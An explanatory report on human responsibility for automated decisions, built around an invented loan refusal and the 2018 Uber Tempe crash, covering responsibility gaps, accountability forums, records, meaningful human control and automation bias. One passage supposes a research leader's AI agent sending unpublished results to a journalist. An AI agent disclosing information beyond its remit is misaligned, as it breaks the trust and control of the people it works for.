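# Traceability and auditability as conditions for human responsibility for automated decisions

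## What does it mean to be responsible for an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that affects someone and is made either by software or by a person relying mainly on software's advice. Banks refuse loans this way, insurers settle claims, and driver-assistance systems steer cars. When such a decision goes wrong, someone usually names a responsible person or company, but it is less clear what being responsible means. Much of the debate concerns traceability and auditability. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the system, data, choices and people that produced it. Auditability is the capacity of a system and its records to withstand an independent check.

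### A refused loan

In an invented case, a self-employed decorator asks a bank for a loan of £12,000. The bank runs the application through a credit-scoring model bought from a supplier, and the model returns a score of 612. The bank's risk committee raised the pass mark from 600 to 620 in the spring, so the screen recommends refusal. A caseworker clicks "confirm" and the bank sends the refusal. An executive had approved the model's deployment the year before. The supplier's engineers had trained the model mostly on salaried borrowers, so it underrates people with irregular earnings. With better data, the decorator would have scored 640.

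In AI regulation, the supplier is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the caseworker is a human reviewer, whose job is to check, approve or override a system's output. This arrangement is common. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms already used AI and that third parties supplied a third of the applications.

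### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, University of York, 2025) analyses the parts of the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a system's output, a human or institutional decision, action or omission, or a consequence of any of these. The paper adapts four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal, role, legal and moral.

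Specifying which event someone is responsible for clears up some confusion. The executive is clearly responsible for the decision to deploy the model. Whether the executive is also responsible for this refusal, which resulted from that decision a year later, is a separate question.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense, since an actor has it by being even a minor cause of the occurrence. The York team suggest testing for it with the NESS condition from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the loan case, a score of 612, a pass mark of 620 and a click on "confirm" together suffice for a refusal. Without any one of them, the other two would not suffice. For example, the decorator would have got the money at the old pass mark of 600. The engineers' choice of training data helped to produce the 612, and the executive's sign-off put the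 model into use, so they are causes too. The test also identifies causes that the simpler question "would it have happened anyway?" misses. If the application also broke an affordability rule that triggers refusal by itself, removing either the low score or the broken rule would change nothing. Yet each belongs to a set that suffices without the other, so both count as causes.

Role responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues ask whether such an assignment is clear, suits its context, is achievable with the support available, and leaves the person free of conflicting duties. The caseworker's role may well fail the last two tests. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a personnel officer rates job applicants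 with scoring software. Her training did not cover the tool's limits, her managers press her to use it in every case, and she has little time to do anything else.

Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. In negligence, the main basis of civil liability in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a harm within the duty's scope. A refused loan fits these requirements poorly, because a lender may owe applicants no duty of care when deciding whether to lend. Discrimination or data-protection law seems a more likely basis for a claim. Either way, the claim would probably be against the bank, which is a legal person and generally answers for what its employees do at work. The supplier has a contract with the bank but not with the decorator.

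The executive is more exposed than the other individuals, since Britain's senior managers regime allows regulators to pursue individual managers for failings in their area. How the regime applies to AI is unsettled. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, replied in an opinion piece for Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), that the collection shed little light on what the FCA expects.

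Moral responsibility has the most demanding conditions. On the York account, an occurrence is attributable to a person only if that person was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise (the control condition), and could have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition). To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another.

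The four senses depend on each other, but only in one direction. Liability and moral attribution both require causation, and liability also requires a legal duty. Neither causation nor a duty is enough by itself, so a complete list of causes and job descriptions still leaves blame open. Applied to the loan, the senses come apart like this:

| Actor | Role | Causal | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
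| Supplier's engineers | Build and document a sound model | Yes, through the training data | Their employer answers to the bank under contract | Depends on what they knew and disclosed |
| Risk committee | Set a defensible pass mark | Yes, through the rise to 620 | Mostly the bank answers | Depends on the warnings it had |
| Caseworker | Review each recommendation | Yes, through the click | Mostly the bank answers | Depends on time, training and power to refuse |
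| Executive | Make sure the model is fit for use | Yes, through the sign-off | Possibly answers to the regulator in person | Depends on the checks before sign-off |
| The model | A task, with no duties | Yes | None | None |

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be morally responsible because it is not a voluntary actor, meaning that it cannot choose to act differently. It is also not a legal person in any jurisdiction. An inquiry that ends at "the model refused" has therefore not yet found who is responsible.

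Many entries in the moral column are "depends" because the story so far leaves out the facts that would settle them. If the engineers wrote in the model's documentation that it performed poorly for self-employed people, and the committee raised the pass mark without reading it, the committee could have foreseen the harm. If the engineers knew and told no one, they bear more of the blame. Or perhaps nobody at the bank understood the model well enough to foresee the harm. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported from the 2024 survey that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the extreme case, in which a harm seems to call for a responsible person but no one meets the conditions.

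### Answering to a forum

A person can be responsible for something without ever having to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The York team also use "accountable" to mean "deserving blame", but from here on the word has Bovens's meaning. For the loan, the forum might be a court, a regulator, an ombudsman or the bank's own auditors. It would first ask for the facts, such as the score, the pass mark and who approved each, then question the bank about whether its conduct was good enough, and finally pass judgement.

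Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because an actor who faces no possible sanction is only volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, since many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to formally punish anyone. On his view, publishing documents is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine them.

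In the decorator's case, the easiest person to question knows the least. *Towards Accountability* applies this point to the personnel officer. She can truthfully say that she used the software because it seemed the fairest and most accurate method in the time she had. That explanation should still satisfy nobody, because she does not know that the tool is unsuited to the post she is filling. If the public may question her but may not question her managers or the software's developer, answerability exists in form only.

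A forum gains little more by questioning the software directly. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same kind of test to AI systems themselves and finds that too often people cannot question them, discuss the answers or impose a sanction. The forum therefore has to question people, and those people need records to answer from. Accountability and records have long been linked. Bovens, following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, traces the modern concept of accountability to the reign of William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books.

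### Traceability and auditability

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) sets a broad standard for what those people should be able to produce. Traceability means establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that connects the system's workings to human decisions. For the loan, an account of how the system worked covers the decorator's data, the model version and the 612. An account of how it was created covers the training on salaried borrowers and any tests the supplier ran. An account of its purpose would include the committee's reason for moving to 620. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between records from a system, which describe what it did, and records about it, which describe how an organisation commissioned, built and monitored it.

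Records about purpose are the most likely to be missing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that software teams keep detailed version histories almost without effort but record changes to goals or requirements haphazardly, if at all. The supplier could probably recover every edit to the model's code, but the reason for 620 may survive only in an email.

A complete trail would not by itself show whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. The paper argues that such a relationship is not in itself a justification. An investigator may be able to link the new pass mark to a committee meeting, and the meeting to a report on defaults, and still not know whether the report was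 a good reason for the change.

That judgement requires a standard and someone independent to apply it, so it depends on auditability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. This includes the conditions that make an audit possible, such as documentation and access to logs, the time-ordered records that a system writes as it runs. If the bank let no outsider see the files, its system could be perfectly traceable for the bank's own purposes but still not auditable.

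Neither transparency nor explainability can replace traceability and auditability, though they are often treated as substitutes. Transparency means that information about a system is available. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published part of the code that ranks posts in its users' feeds. Anyone could read that code, but they could not learn from it why one post reached one user on a given evening, because that also depended on the user's data and the models then running. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) connects the platform to research on "decision provenance", whose proponents argue that accountability requires following data across technical and organisational boundaries as well as inspecting a model.

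Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its results. The bank might write to the decorator that "irregular income" was the main reason for the refusal. Even if this explanation is accurate, the decorator learns nothing from it about the training data, the new pass mark or who approved either. An audit doesn't require an explanation. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The reporters compared its scores with what defendants later did and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The maker disputed the conclusion, but the reporters could make the comparison without knowing how COMPAS computed a score.

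### Records and the responsible person

The bank could respond by naming its head of consumer lending as the "responsible person" on a form. This report examines the claim that such a name is only a label without traceable, checkable records.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), on the companies that build the most advanced AI, calls for a named person on every decision. The name goes in a record, made before anyone acts on the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. This is meant to prevent committees from obscuring who is responsible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an organisation creates an illusion of accountability when it places a nominal human approver at the end of an automated process.

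The claim has a weak form and a strong form, which need separate arguments. In the weak form, records are necessary to verify who is responsible. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen's point that a forum has to establish facts and assign causes before it can judge conduct. Courts managed for centuries with witnesses, and witnesses may be enough for the committee, whose members can recall why they chose 620. But nobody remembers which version of the model processed which inputs, so establishing that requires records.

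*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that when an AI agent reaches a result through many steps, a log that lets an investigator put those steps in order does not settle which component caused the outcome. The investigator must also be able to rerun one step with a different action while holding the other chance factors fixed. The equivalent in the loan case is simply to compare 612 with 600, which is possible only if someone kept both numbers.

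The strong claim that no one can be responsible without records looks false as a general statement. A committee that raises a pass mark is responsible for doing so even if no one takes minutes, and a manager who shreds the minutes is no less to blame for the decisions they recorded.

But the strong form is somewhat plausible for control and knowledge, because those conditions depend on what a person could do and foresee at the time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) claims that people cannot control AI without transparency, and cites as proof the recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it discriminated against women. But Amazon found the fault and stopped the tool, so the example does not prove the claim. The caseworker is a better example, because someone who can see neither the model's known weakness with self-employed applicants nor the reason for the new pass mark has little basis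 for overruling a score of 612. If the bank never recorded those things, or never showed them to the people clicking "confirm", the caseworker may not meet the conditions for blame, and some of the responsibility may belong to whoever decided not to keep the records.

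## Can a person be responsible for what a learning system does?

In the loan case, somebody could have known better. The engineers could have tested their model on self-employed applicants, and the risk committee could have asked them to. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn from experience can cause harm when nobody was in a position to know better. Philosophers have disputed his argument ever since.

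### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual sets out what a device will do, and an operator who uses the device as directed accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Matthias thinks society would not blame the technician and would bear the loss itself.

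Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It photographs each stretch of ground, stores the picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars. The argument that Matthias draws from such cases runs roughly as follows:

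1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use cannot predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet that requirement.
3. There are no other candidates.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias assumes there are no other candidates. He also thinks that people will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, and that society therefore has to deal with the gap in its moral practice and its laws.

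### Can anyone foresee what a learning system will do?

The programmer of a conventional program writes every statement in it and can, in principle, find every error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people discover its behaviour by testing it. With reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and if it keeps learning in use, even testing is inconclusive. Matthias describes sixteen lifts in a 90-floor tower that learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference and must unlearn this afterwards. Such a system has to make mistakes to adapt. If it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour before an important meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

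The lifts are a persuasive example because they never stop learning. The argument is weaker for a model that its supplier trains once and then freezes. If the decorator's bank used a frozen model, the supplier could have tested it on thousands of invented self-employed applicants before release and seen the low scores, so it would have been unaware of them only because it had not tested for them.

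Another question is what a person must foresee to be responsible. Matthias argues in a footnote that it is not enough for makers to predict error rates, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that any given lift will. But people often blame someone who knew only the odds. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), points out that a self-driving car can have only certain kinds of accidents. Its owner knows, or should know, that it might hit a cyclist, even though they cannot know when or where.

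*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that people are responsible for actions under a description, so a person can be responsible for an action under one description but not another. Someone who flips a switch and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. The bank could not have foreseen refusing this decorator, but it could probably have foreseen refusing some creditworthy people with irregular earnings, and the decorator has a complaint under that description.

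Some harms would still come as a surprise. Baum and colleagues note that a well-tested system may fail when features of a case combine in an unusual way, and that developers often cannot test for bias because their data omits characteristics such as sexual orientation. According to the handbook chapter, autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, but there may be one when the consequences were unforeseeable. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add a further difficulty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes streams of small actions that may each have low stakes but whose combined harm becomes visible only afterwards.

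### Control of the act, or of the choice to deploy?

People are often responsible for events they could not control at the time. The handbook chapter gives the example of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure but could have chosen not to drive. Philosophers make the same point about drunk drivers, whose responsibility they trace to the decision to drink.

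On this view, controlling an earlier choice while knowing the risk is enough to make a person responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies this to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias anticipated this reply. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without a proper warning, but called that a different point and added that there might have been no safer system to sell.

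Part of the disagreement is about which standard to apply. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out two versions of the control and knowledge conditions. Where responsibility depends on intention and culpability, a person must have chosen freely and actually known the facts. Where it depends on risk and negligence, it is enough that they caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides this difference. The manufacturer in his lift example is not responsible under the first version but might well be under the second.

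The epilepsy case has limits, though. The driver seems blameworthy because it was wrong to drive with that risk. People don't blame a surgeon for a death in a sensible operation merely because she knew that some patients die. Baum and colleagues call responsibility "indirect" when it comes from an earlier fault, such as failing to stay informed. If a company carefully chose the least biased hiring system that anyone could build, there may be no earlier fault behind an occasional discriminatory result. So a careless choice to deploy a system closes the responsibility gap, but a reasonable one may leave it open.

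*Anticipatory Human Oversight* argues that a person can have to answer for what a system does even without being at fault, which it calls strict moral answerability. The paper imagines a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so she sets rules in advance, including when the agent must consult her, then inspects its logs and revises the rules. If the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, she has to answer for that because she had the opportunity to take precautions. An earlier paper, *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), holds that people can also make themselves answerable voluntarily, before or after the harm. Both proposals give the injured person someone to question, but neither establishes that anyone deserves blame.

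*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes allocating responsibility partly by who expected to benefit personally. In the loan case, this would probably shift responsibility from the caseworker towards more senior people at the bank. Expected benefit seems a good basis for deciding who should pay, but a weaker one for deciding who did wrong.

All of these replies assume that someone made the earlier choice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI system that people come to trust to settle disputes and that keeps running after its owner has gone. Someone deployed it, but the system or the world may since have changed in ways that person could not have anticipated.

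### Many hands

More often, there are too many people who might be responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible for what. The handbook chapter's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, so there was no responsibility gap, but it was difficult to find out who they were and how much each had contributed.

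Baum and colleagues think the problem can go deeper, because each contribution may be harmless by itself. In the loan case, for example, neither the engineers' choice of data nor the committee's new pass mark would have produced the refusal alone. Both groups had control, since either could have prevented the refusal, but each may have been unaware of what the other had done.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds "many things" to the problem of many hands. A crash may result from a faulty sensor together with the software that relies on it, as in the loss of Lion Air flight 610. Investigators must then ask who was responsible for the sensor, the software and the connection between them. Contributions are also spread over time, since programmers may inherit code from people nobody can now find.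 Coeckelbergh says that attributing responsibility is a problem when there is no record of who did what and when.

Some recent work holds that learning systems add nothing fundamentally new. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) claims that responsibility is abundant, with many people responsible for the same harm. Matthias himself has turned to organisations, and said in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

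An organisation could try to avoid the problem by giving one person the whole decision. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) attributes a relevant theorem to Braham and van Hees. It concerns groups whose members each judge options, such as job candidates, against several criteria. If the group's procedure never leaves a gap in responsibility and never fragments it (roughly, splits it into pieces), then a single member must determine every outcome. The theorem does not directly apply to companies that buy software, but it suggests that a committee cannot always have both shared decisions and undivided responsibility.

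### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias identified one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. They point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before machines could learn.

A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient. The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe explanations to what Bovens calls a forum. When a benefits office automates its decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private contractors that may be unwilling to disclose how their systems work. A gap in active responsibility arises when people who build or use a system do not recognise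 their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern.

The gaps need to be separated because a remedy for one may not close the others. A no-fault compensation fund does not help the doctor explain a diagnosis. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, concludes that AI creates no culpability gap but does create gaps in accountability and active responsibility. In the loan case, for example, the committee may deserve blame for raising the pass mark carelessly, while the caseworker, the only person the decorator can reach, cannot explain the decision.

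### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a remedy, a standard first proposed for autonomous weapons. They use the 2018 version by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations.

Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* counts a system as tracking a reason if the system would behave differently were the reason different. The bank's reason for refusing people is presumably that they are unlikely to repay. If two applicants are equally likely to repay and only the salaried one passes, the model is tracking something else. The model need not do all the tracking, since a caseworker with the time and authority to read bank statements could correct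 it. The reasons can also be remote from any single action. A self-driving car may brake and merge faultlessly and still fail to track its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also recognise their moral role as someone others may hold responsible, and be able to live up to it. Keeping records is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracing. A bank could log every score, version and click and still fail the condition if nobody there understood the model. A farmer who builds a sorting machine, knows its faults and accepts responsibility for it could meet the condition without writing anything down. Tracing is related to, but different from, tracing blame back to an earlier choice, as with the drunk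 driver.

The two conditions can extend responsibility to people whom Matthias left out. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber, which chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the state authorities, which wanted to attract technology companies, also had a share of control and some responsibility for the death. This undermines the assumption that only makers and operators can be responsible, but it does not prove that someone always is. Meaningful human control is a standard for designing systems, and a system's failure to meet it is mainly a reason not to have deployed that system.

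### Answering to people and understanding the reasons

Most of the debate concerns the person who acts. Coeckelbergh also starts with that person, using Aristotle's view that an action is voluntary only if it originates in the agent and the agent is not ignorant of what they are doing. Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using, which modern philosophers tend to leave out. A banker who refuses credit based on a model she does not understand is ignorant of her instrument.

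But Coeckelbergh thinks that she also fails the applicant, who can rightfully ask why. In his view, responsibility is a relation between someone who acts and someone affected, and explanations matter because the affected person is owed one. The software has to be transparent enough for a human to give that explanation, but it does not have to produce the explanation itself. This account has the considerable advantage that it still applies when nobody deserves blame.

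Baum and colleagues doubt that an answer is always enough. In their example, a fully automated hiring system ranks a Black applicant, April, last because of her race and gender. They compare her with someone harmed by a natural disaster. Neither would have anyone to blame, but many people built and used the system that harmed April, so leaving her in the same position as the disaster's victim seems unjust. They therefore want a human to make the final decision in many high-stakes cases.

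In the revised example, Herbert, a personnel manager, makes the decision based on the system's recommendation. If he reasonably trusts the system and cannot see why it rejected April, he knows that he is turning her down but not that he is discriminating against her. Suppose an explanation shows that the system relied on her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert may notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and he can check how similar candidates fared. If he rejects her without checking, he is a much better candidate for blame than he would be without the explanation.

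Their argument is strongest when Herbert and the system disagree. Herbert thinks April belongs among the top three candidates, and the system does not rank her there. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice to follow or overrule it is arbitrary. When the two agree, the recommendation makes no difference. The authors concede that a system's track record will sometimes be enough to decide whether to follow it, and that a self-driving car may leave no time for explanations.

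*Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental evidence linking responsibility to knowledge and control. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are. Giving Herbert an explanation makes him responsible only if he can use it; otherwise he is just a convenient person to blame.

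### Could a gap be a good thing?

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss one such argument, in which Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse when no one is culpable, and society accepts this if the builders made the risk as low as technically feasible and also limited the risk to each individual. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people still dispute what the standard for AI should be. They also worry about leaving experts to set that standard, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence.

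Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) go further and argue that there is a reason to welcome responsibility gaps. They imagine a government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide applications for financial aid, where both make the same errors equally often. A wrongful refusal has a victim in either case, but if an official makes it, the official is also responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for the official. If the AI system makes it, no one is responsible. The government therefore has one reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

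The obvious harms of being a wrongdoer are guilt and punishment, but on one view wrongdoing makes a life go worse even if nobody ever finds out. The example given is a daughter, Anna, who has been in a fight in which one person attacked and the other defended herself. No evidence survives and neither person remembers the fight. A parent would still hope that Anna was not the attacker.

One objection is that automation also deprives officials of the good of deciding correctly. One reply is that correct and wrong decisions do not simply cancel out. Suppose each correct decision counts for +10 and each wrong one for −10. An official who decides two applications correctly scores 20, and so does one who decides three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. Most people would rather have made only the two correct decisions.

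Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to defenders of gaps that a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, much as a calamity is. This does not refute Munch and colleagues, who claim only that gaps are good in one respect. A more serious problem is that they assume errors stay equal whether or not anyone is responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that people take more care when others can blame them. If so, removing everyone's responsibility may lead to more wrongful refusals, which would harm the applicants in order to spare the officials.

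### What records can change

Records most directly affect what people can foresee. A model's first refusal of a creditworthy decorator may surprise everyone, but by the tenth, a bank that logs and reviews complaints should know that this happens. Whoever keeps the model running after that knows the risk, so part of the responsibility gap may close with time. This works better for a frozen model than for Matthias's lifts, because a system's past failures are a weaker guide to its next one if it has changed since.

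Records can also be evidence of what a person knew. A dated message in which the engineers warn the committee about self-employed applicants is good evidence that the committee could have foreseen the refusals. It is weaker evidence that anyone understood the warning, and tracing requires that understanding. If no such message exists, perhaps nobody knew, or somebody knew and chose not to write it down.

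But a record cannot give people control they lacked at the time. A perfect log of the Mars vehicle's last minutes would show why it fell, but would not have shortened the signal delay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly note, in discussing transparency, that a few experts may be able to work out a complex system's behaviour slowly, after the fact, even though nobody could have predicted it. To find someone who had control, an investigator usually has to look further back, to when a person could have delayed the release, narrowed the system's task or insisted on a way to stop it. Records from that period can show who had those options and what they did with them.

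## Does a human reviewer make the decision a human one?

Formally, the caseworker who clicked "confirm" made the decision to refuse the decorator. If the caseworker examined the case and could realistically have reached a different answer, the decision was at least partly theirs. If they approved whatever appeared on the screen, the software in effect made the decision, but the caseworker's approval means that a person can now be blamed for it.

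### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine often let its output replace their own checking. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, someone follows the machine's advice even though better information contradicts it, as when a caseworker refuses the decorator despite having three years of healthy bank statements open on the desk.

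Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond to an automated aid's mistakes in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the gauges were reliable.

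### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over its behaviour, and the system and its makers keep their reputation. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses a related term, "liability sink", for an operator who takes the blame for outputs that they did not create and may not sufficiently understand.

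Both terms imply that the blame is at least partly misplaced. Whether it is depends on what the person could have seen and done, and on who put them in that position, so it has to be established case by case.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, offers evidence on this question that few other cases can match, because the car recorded almost everything. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

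| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times | Looking down |
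| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle fully in the path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
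| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after | – | Brakes |

The system detected the pedestrian in time but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Once it recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for a second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, leaving any further action to the operator.

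The evidence against the operator is strong. A cabin camera filmed her taking a phone from a backpack before the trip and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at that area, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet operators use to report unusual events, but according to its data, she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

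But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which was to stay vigilant while the car drove itself along a route she had already completed 73 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people trust a system enough to stop watching it closely. She could respond to an alert when she had time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash came a fifth of a second before impact.

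Several of Uber's decisions made the operator less likely to pay attention and made the consequences worse if she didn't. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew from two operators to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

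Uber also had reason to know that operators were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 its managers caught 18 of them on video, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But they watched the videos infrequently and kept records only of violations, so the company could not document how often it checked. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

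The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with the victim's family without admitting liability, so no court examined the company's share of responsibility.

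### Who dropped out of view?

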